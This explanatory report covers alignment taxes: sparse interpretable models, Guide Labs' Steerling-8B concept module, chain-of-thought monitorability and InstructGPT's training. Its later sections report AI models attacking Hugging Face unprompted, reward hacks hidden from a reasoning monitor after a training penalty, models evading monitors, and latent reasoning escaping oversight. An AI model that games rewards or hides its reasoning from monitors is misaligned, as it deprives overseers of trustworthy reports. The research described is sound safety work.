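*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a test that needs no pruning. A language model wrote a short explanation of when a given weight matters, and the researchers checked it against text that model had not seen. The explanations passed for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. By this measure, which does not depend on the disputed circuits, the sparse models were easier to understand, though most of their weights still had no explanation that passed.

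### The price of sparse weights

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model of equal capability, as measured by training loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Gao and colleagues also measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability. If the total number of weights stays the same and more of them are zero, the circuits become smaller but the model predicts text less well. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same and the model gets larger, both capability and interpretability improve. A larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. However, they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still describes this as difficult.

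Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. By Leike's measure, this is an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Even the low end is at the limit of what Leike could imagine accepting for AI systems that do alignment research.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fast because they contain special circuitry for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, this circuitry can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A program can use the fast circuitry and spend nearly all its time multiplying zeros, or it can multiply only the nonzero weights on the slower part. A chip designed for sparse models would do better, but it would need extra wiring to route each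 weight separately, so Gao and colleagues think it could never match a dense chip of the same size.

Other inefficiencies might be reduced. Many neurons die during training and contribute nothing, and the early stages save no computation because the method starts with a dense model. But Gao and colleagues conclude from the hardware limit alone that models trained this way "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

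OpenAI therefore proposes using them as research tools. One plan is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and learn which patterns to look for in stronger ones. Another is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate internal states between the two. In a first test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test with colons worked less well. If researchers can make bridges work for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, customers could keep using the fast dense model and only researchers would need to run the sparse one.

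Making only part of a model sparse may also reduce the loss of capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a model with a sparse core and a dense output stage, which loses less capability than a fully sparse one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts with a model that has already had ordinary training and makes only its attention sparse. Circuits far smaller than those of dense models could then explain most of its behaviour, though according to the paper they should not be treated as complete explanations.

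### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Guide Labs started from an older design called a concept bottleneck. A bottleneck model for chest X-rays might first estimate whether the lungs contain fluid and whether the heart is enlarged, then make a diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor can read the estimates and correct a wrong one. The design needs a list of concepts and examples labelled with those concepts, and nobody had such a list for everything people write about.

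Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company labelled the training text for Steerling-8B with concepts. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, producing 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts such as "Risk and Danger". Guide Labs then trained a small model to label the whole training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens. In effect, the labels gave the text meaningful columns, like those in a table of data. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, running the labelling model would have taken only about 2% as much computation as training Steerling-8B.

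Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The concept module comes after the last of its 32 layers. At that point the model has turned the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, and an ordinary model would convert this directly into a score for every token it might write. The module first splits the hidden state into three parts:

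h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the known concepts, each of which has its own direction (another list of 4,096 numbers) and a weight for how active it is. The contribution of the unknown concepts is u. The model learns these by itself, without labels, and there are three times as many of them. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the last step of the model is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

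score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights that the model uses to score y. Suppose the word "deposit" gets a score of 5. The user might see that 2 points came from a concept about tenancy law, 1 from a concept about money, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token, so the list is short enough to read. Steerling-8B can also show which words of the prompt mattered most and which training passages resemble its answer, though Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused it.

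Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, detecting the labelled concepts, making the unknown concepts cover what the labelled ones leave out, and keeping the two kinds independent. It also randomly drops some of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

### Steering by concept

A user can also make Steerling-8B write more or less about a concept without changing the prompt or retraining the model. To steer towards a concept, the program adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in the model's later layers, at every position that is still blank. To steer away, it subtracts the direction and lowers the scores of words associated with the concept. When Guide Labs tried simply subtracting a publishing concept's contribution from the scores, the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell as intended, but those of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rose. The final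 method therefore only lowers scores.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested an early version of the model on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each, and used another language model to judge the results. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from almost zero to 0.78, while the text kept 84% of its original quality.

The June report compared steering with the obvious alternative, which is to put the concept's name and description in the prompt. The judge scored both the concept and the text quality from 0 to 2, and the last column combines them in a way that penalises doing badly on either:

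| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly, but prompting produced much better text and had the higher combined score. The first three rows describe the model before a final training stage that included training with steering applied. This was necessary because the model had not previously been exposed to such interventions, and steering had no effect at any strength for roughly a third of the less common concepts. Even after this stage, steering only matched what prompting had achieved on the earlier version. Nguyen argues that prompts are less reliable because a hostile user can override them. This would be a good reason to prefer steering, but neither test involved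 hostile users.

### Testing the claim of a small, fixed cost

Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models to measure what the module costs. Two families wrote from left to right, as most language models do, and two used diffusion. One family of each type had the concept module and the other did not. The company trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, found the best loss for that budget, and fitted the curve

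best loss = a × C^α

where C is the number of operations used in training. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second fit estimated the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the model had. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Family | Compute budgets | α | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
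| Left to right, with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1×10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with module | 10¹⁹ to 3.1×10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

Guide Labs concludes that the module imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". But the offset it describes is a change in exponents like α, and the gap between two curves with different exponents is not fixed. Taken literally, these exponents mean that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 2% more with the module than without it for left-to-right models, and about 4% more for diffusion models. Large enough models would then predict text better with the module.

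Guide Labs does not believe this, and its explanation is sensible. Every model uses the same list of concepts, which handicaps the small ones most. The module makes up 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million, but only 4% at 8 billion. The smallest models therefore have an unusually bad loss, which seems to improve quickly with size as the handicap shrinks. The fitted floors also support this explanation, because they should depend mostly on how predictable the text is, yet they are about 0.7 lower with the module. If the handicap explains the steeper curves, we can't infer much from them about models large enough to escape it.

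The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes. The budgets in the table differ by a factor of about 50, and the families with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6×10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs trained no version of it without the module. Extrapolating from the smaller diffusion models with the module gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is good evidence that such models scale predictably, but it doesn't show how low the loss would have been without the module.

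The effect on the best model size is even less clear. As compute grows, the module makes the best size grow faster in left-to-right models (the exponent rises from 0.53 to 0.62) and more slowly in diffusion models (it falls from 0.63 to 0.50). However, the text of an appendix gives the last figure as 0.69, which would mean faster growth in diffusion models too. The data do support a weaker claim, that there is no sign of a growing penalty across a tenfold range of compute.

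The module's small share of the parameters would also grow if more concepts were added. It now uses about 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters, or about 320 million, for about 135,000 known and unknown concepts. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. With ten times the current number, a module of the same design would need about 3.2 billion parameters, more than 40% as many as the rest of the model.

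The comparison leaves out whatever was lost by choosing diffusion, because it adds the module to diffusion models that already exist. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because a model trained on blanked-out text has learned what a missing word looks like, which gives a sound way to measure how much each word of the prompt matters. The choice led to at least some loss during development, when a schedule that blanked out too much text late in training lowered Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to about a quarter below its best. The company had to repair the damage by training on another 150 billion tokens.

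### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Guide Labs compared the finished model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. By its account, each of the six had used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. The table gives the average and two of the individual scores, for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | Average of seven | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
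| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or roughly 10%, behind the other six models' average of 57.8, and nearly 16 points behind the best. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and would be behind both on the average of the other six benchmarks. The final stage of its training particularly targeted maths and raised its GSM8K score from 14 to 44.

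This is a respectable result for a model trained on relatively little compute, and it shows that an interpretable language model need not be hopelessly weak. But the models differ in training data and design as well as compute, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap the module caused. Whatever the cause, a customer choosing this model would have to value the explanations and steering enough to accept the gap.

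Guide Labs' most direct evidence on whether the module reduces capability comes from a smaller experiment. In the finished model, the residual ε is whatever the concepts leave out, so k, u and ε always add up to the original hidden state, and the module outputs exactly what it took in. The module is unlikely to reduce capability greatly, since it restricts the model only through its effect on training.

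The company also tried removing the residual from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. The loss was clearly worse from the start and never recovered. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four endings, the score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs called the penalty large and persistent, and kept the residual.

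### Training on an interpretability score

A LessWrong post about the model *Steerling-8B* objected that Guide Labs trains it to match its internal activity to labelled concepts. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to give the expected readings while computing its answers in some other way. Some developers avoid penalising a model's written reasoning for the same reason. The post warned that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its concepts had no real effect on its answers.

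The June report sets out five conditions that an explanation should meet, which can serve as an answer:

- **Nativeness:** the concept is part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the concept's stated contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes it.
- **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** the label accurately describes what the concept's variable contains.
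- **Coverage:** the concepts account for enough of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

Adding the scores meets the conditions of nativeness and agreement at the last step of the model. If a concept contributes 2 points to a word's score, removing it and leaving everything else alone lowers the score by exactly 2. But if the program recalculated the residual after the change, the residual would absorb the missing 2 points and the score would stay the same. The guarantee also begins only at the hidden state. The 32 layers that produce that state are as hard to read as those of any other model, and Guide Labs says it does not claim the entire model is understandable.

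A concept's label can also be wrong even when its contribution to each score is calculated exactly. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that carries hidden information about gender, a problem researchers call concept leakage. A user who read the label would misunderstand what the model was relying on.

Guide Labs asked annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how well several possible names fitted the words most strongly associated with a concept, without telling them where the names came from. The company's labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts scored much lower. The labels are evidently good names for groups of words in the training text, but this test doesn't show whether the model's internal variables contain what the labels describe. To check that, a language model rated how well each label matched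 the words that its concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

One of Guide Labs' experiments shows how easily the labels can end up inaccurate. During training, the program sometimes replaced the model's own estimates of the concepts with the correct labels. When Guide Labs phased this out early in a small model, the score for how well the labels matched the words stalled at about 2.6 instead of rising to 3.7. Capability did not change, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed that the labels were a poor guide to the model. But the score held up when the company phased out the correct labels at the end of Steerling-8B's training, after the concepts had settled.

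Guide Labs also reports that concepts account for 88% of Steerling-8B's scores, but this coverage figure is less reassuring than it seems because it counts known and unknown concepts together. A model could have high coverage while relying mainly on concepts that nobody has named. The named concepts are mostly topics, and only about 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, so the list is little help to someone checking for deception or other dangerous behaviour.

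The explanations are therefore not empty, but the objection is a fair warning about what they mean. Guide Labs reports four interpretability measures, and three of them track things the model was trained to improve, so good scores on those three are weak evidence. The match between labels and words is better evidence, because the main stage of training did not directly reward it.

### Why the two results are compatible

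If a sparse model and Steerling-8B both close a Python string with a double quotation mark, the sparse model's circuit shows how the model detected the opening mark, classified it as single or double, and copied the result forward. Steerling-8B might show that a concept about text formatting added 1.5 points to the double mark's score, but it would not show how the model identified the opening mark, because earlier layers did that.

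OpenAI and Guide Labs define interpretability differently. OpenAI calls a model interpretable if a few connections are enough to explain how it does a task, while Guide Labs requires that each output score divide into contributions that people can name. OpenAI restricts every weight matrix in the model. Guide Labs leaves the layers dense and adds a module at the end, with a residual that lets through anything the module's concepts miss. OpenAI's method could therefore reduce capability a lot even if Guide Labs' method reduces it only a little. When Guide Labs removed the residual and tightened its own restriction, its model also lost capability.

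The relevant estimate depends on what the buyer needs. A publisher trying to keep a topic out of generated text can use named concepts at the output, even if some of the labels are imperfect. An auditor checking whether a model is misleading its users needs to see how the earlier layers reached their result, so OpenAI's estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the compute is more relevant.

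## Keeping a model's written reasoning informative

OpenAI built its sparse models to be readable, even though this took a huge amount of computation. With written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, readability was a by-product. Developers trained models to write out their working because it improved the answers.

### Why models reason in words

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before writing the next token. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. A model multiplying 347 by 86 can write 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then take both results back in as input and add them to get 29,842. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) argues that people can monitor models because transformers have to write out difficult reasoning and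 struggle to keep information out of the text even when instructed to.

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, without grading the reasoning that comes before them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a model therefore has no direct incentive to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. A reasoning model is both more capable and easier to check than a model that answers at once, so on this comparison the alignment tax is negative.

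In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford noted that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Fortune*).

### What the text leaves out

Most of a model's computation never appears in its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) accepts this and sets a more modest standard, under which a reader should be able to tell whether something was a key factor in the answer. If a prompt contains the answer key to an exam, the reader needs to know whether the model relied on it, but not how its layers found the right line.

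Written reasoning doesn't always meet even this standard. The paper reports that monitoring sometimes failed even when the model needed the text to reach its answer. For example, a model may need to write out a long calculation but choose its method for a reason it never mentions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, therefore distinguishes access to the reasoning from evidence that it is faithful, and finds that current research has not established its faithfulness.

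Users often don't have access either. OpenAI shows them only summaries of its models' reasoning. Pachocki explains that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning. A company would presumably want to train any text its customers read to be polite and accurate. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helped keep it informative for OpenAI, but users have to trust a summary they can't check.

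### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, here another language model, to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The company built 13 tests of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer.
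- **Process:** experts list the few ways of solving a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI's charts use a score called G-mean²:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80 of 100 programs that cheat and clears 90 of 100 that don't scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores about 0.25.

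Hints are harder to score, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore argues that a rise in one of OpenAI's measures need not mean the monitor has become better at detecting the hint's influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 80. A monitor that flags 45 of the 80 scores 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. But a monitor that flagged 60 of the 80 at random would get a perfect score, so the score corrects for how many runs should be flagged without showing that the monitor flagged the right ones.

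With those reservations, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. Reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer reasoning generally revealed more. Two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs did not make the models noticeably harder to monitor. Monitoring failed most clearly on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the reasoning revealed very little.

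### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also trained a series of models, using up to 100 times as much computing power in the first phase of training for some as for others. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared those with the same average score on science, maths and programming problems. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model's written reasoning revealed more. A large model does more computation for each token, which leaves more room for reasoning that it doesn't write down.

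The small model's longer reasoning takes more computing power, and OpenAI calls the cost a monitorability tax. Some made-up figures show how it works. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 50 billion needs 6,000. At two operations per parameter per token, the costs are:

| Model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
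| Small, long reasoning | 6,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Large, same budget as the small model | 1,500 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

The small model uses 50% more compute than the large one for the same result, which is a 50% tax by Leike's measure. OpenAI also uses the term for the difference in scores when both models use the same amount of compute. With the small model's 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, the large model could use 1,500 tokens and would probably score slightly higher. OpenAI describes this loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger.

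Neither version includes waiting time. Models write tokens one after another, so if the small model in the example writes three times as fast, its answer still takes twice as long. A customer might mind the delay more than the computing cost. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the exact shape of the trade-off is uncertain.

In other models, greater capability doesn't reliably come with greater monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that better maths performance went with more informative reasoning in one small model and less informative reasoning in another. Training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced one model's performance.

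Another option, which takes less compute, is to question the model after it finishes. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning that followed. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's reply alone helped less, because models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. The developer generates the extra text only when an answer needs a closer look, much as Gooen would limit expensive safety measures to the few dangerous tasks.

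### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described what happened when it accidentally broke the rule against grading a model's reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized the model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job. The grader could see the model's reasoning as well as its solution.

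Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, so silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run only by its reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

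Suppose a program earns 10 points for passing its tests but gets an 8-point penalty if the grader notices a shortcut, which the grader usually does by reading the model's reasoning.

| What the model does | Average points |
|---|---|
| Works honestly and succeeds 40% of the time | 4 |
| Takes a shortcut and writes about it | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 |

Training makes behavior more common when it earns more points. The penalty makes honest work score higher than an open shortcut, as intended, but a silent shortcut scores higher than either. Silent shortcuts can therefore become more common without the model planning to deceive anyone. About one hack in nine was already silent when Google's run began, so training had examples to reinforce.

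The example also fits an earlier result from *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper in which OpenAI researchers deliberately included a monitor's assessment of the reasoning in the reward. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. A developer who stopped early could easily conclude that the method worked.

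For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. It is also a good reason for a rule against penalising what models write in their reasoning. A developer that follows this rule gives up an easy way to discourage bad behaviour so that it can still detect that behaviour in the reasoning.

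The rule is hard to follow. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that Anthropic had a similar training accident. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages and tool calls, so the line between private reasoning and supervised output is becoming less clear.

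### Shorter reasoning

Every token of reasoning costs money and takes time, so developers have a reason to train models to reach the same answer with fewer tokens. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the things that could make its models harder to monitor. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, put the cost of monitoring itself at up to 20% of the cost of running the model in some cases.

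Shorter reasoning can be about as informative as longer reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a version that writes by diffusion, as Steerling-8B does. The diffusion version reasoned more briefly on every test but was about as easy to monitor, possibly because it still wrote many blocks of text in order, so later blocks depended on text people could read.

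### Reasoning without words

A more serious threat is that models may stop using words for much of their reasoning. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. A model can't use all of that capacity, but reducing the hidden state to one token still discards a lot of information. In latent reasoning, the model passes the numbers on directly and doesn't write its reasoning down. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) reports that one such method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than written reasoning.

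A related design, the looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. For example, if a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, each token goes through 120 layers' worth of computation. Looping makes the model deeper without adding weights. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for the largest models, a developer that refused to use loops would need 2 to 10 times as much computing power as a rival that used them.

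In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design in Astra. Pachocki replied that the company had limited it, and that the depth of computation in its current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further.

Looping doesn't by itself remove written reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, points out that looping adds computation before each token, as extra layers do, and that making a model larger can also reduce the text it needs. A developer could therefore give up all the benefits of looping and still see its models' reasoning become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki attributes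 the decline to causes other than architecture, including models' growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Recent models can also sometimes evade monitors when instructed to in tests.

Researchers disagree about how much people could recover from latent reasoning, which a model does without writing words. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that latent reasoning works well only if its steps can be decoded, which would mean that performance and readability go together. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes decoders that partly recover the intermediate results of maths problems. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier researchers had taken for latent reasoning also appeared in models without the relevant loop, and even in untrained ones. Anyone can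 read written reasoning and form a view of it, but a decoder needs testing on each new model before people can trust its output.

### What developers have promised

In a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations called readable reasoning a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety. OpenAI has since released many of its tests so that other developers can report results on them, and has added scores for older models to its safety documents. In the document for Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned. The document doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

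Some people at OpenAI doubt that keeping a model's reasoning readable should be a principle. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Joshua Achiam, who thinks readable reasoning was always too fragile to support long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no replacement. Achiam held to his view, while Shavit pointed to research, much of it by OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on readable reasoning.

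Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to organise an industry-wide standard. If one company gives up an efficient design, it bears the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit of safer AI and can undercut its prices. A shared rule would remove much of that disadvantage, but it would have to be based on something measurable. Auditors could check a limit on computation per token fairly easily, but the limit would miss the effect Raschka describes unless it also covered ordinary layers. A minimum monitorability score would cover both loops and larger models, but it would give companies a reason to train for the score.

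## Training language models to follow instructions

Developers had to train language models deliberately to be controllable, whereas readable reasoning was a by-product of training for better answers. After its first phase of training, a language model can only continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not what the user wanted. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, wrote the story.

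### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a method with three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
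3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

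If a reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%. OpenAI tested reward models on contractors whose rankings the models had not been trained on, and the models predicted about 70% of those contractors' choices correctly. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would have.

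In the third step, training maximised

reward − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after step 1)

The second term penalizes drift away from the model that imitated the demonstrations. Without it, training could produce answers that people dislike but that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

### What customers gained and what benchmarks lost

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only facts from the source, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT took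 less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. OpenAI repaired much of the damage by alternating the reinforcement learning updates with ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's original kind of training data. The scores for the largest models were:

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | With original data mixed in |
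|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension), examples in prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), examples in prompt | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, examples in prompt | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending), examples in prompt | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Training with the mixture took about twice as long, but contractors liked the resulting answers about as much. Ouyang and colleagues also tried increasing the drift penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores, and it lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers.

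The DROP score without examples hardly recovered, but the model probably hadn't lost the skill. After training on the demonstrations alone, it scored only 15.8 without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly better than GPT-3. A model that had forgotten how to read a passage could not relearn it from a few examples in a prompt. More likely, the model had stopped giving the short answers that score well on the test. DROP compares the words of an answer with those of the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44", three of its five words match and it scores about 75 out of 100, though few users would mind the extra words.

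InstructGPT is evidence that safety properties can make a model both more and less useful. Making the model easier to direct helped customers more than making it a hundred times larger, but it also reduced some of the model's capabilities, most clearly translation. How much this loss mattered depended on the customer. About 57% of the requests OpenAI sampled were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for the classification and question-answering that benchmarks mostly test. A company that used GPT-3 to translate documents had more reason to keep using it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the loss of capability small.

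Whoever typed the prompt also had this control. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's (0.40 against 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1). During training, OpenAI had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. Developers who wanted a model to refuse some instructions had to train it further.

### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights. Each step of safety training changes the weights in whatever way most improves the answers to the safety examples, even if the model also uses those weights for arithmetic. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old data, as OpenAI did, counteracts it by training the model on its old skills while it learns new ones.

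*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which measures the tax as the fall in a model's score, treats forgetting as one important cause among several. Others include poor training data and badly judged refusals. (*SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a newer training method, counts only losses, so a model that improved would have a tax of zero, not a negative one.)

The February 2026 paper proposes changing the training step itself. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that determines how a training step changes the model. The program calculates the gradient for the safety examples, and separate gradients for small samples of general data, such as 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes from the safety gradient any part that points along the others:

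new gradient = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

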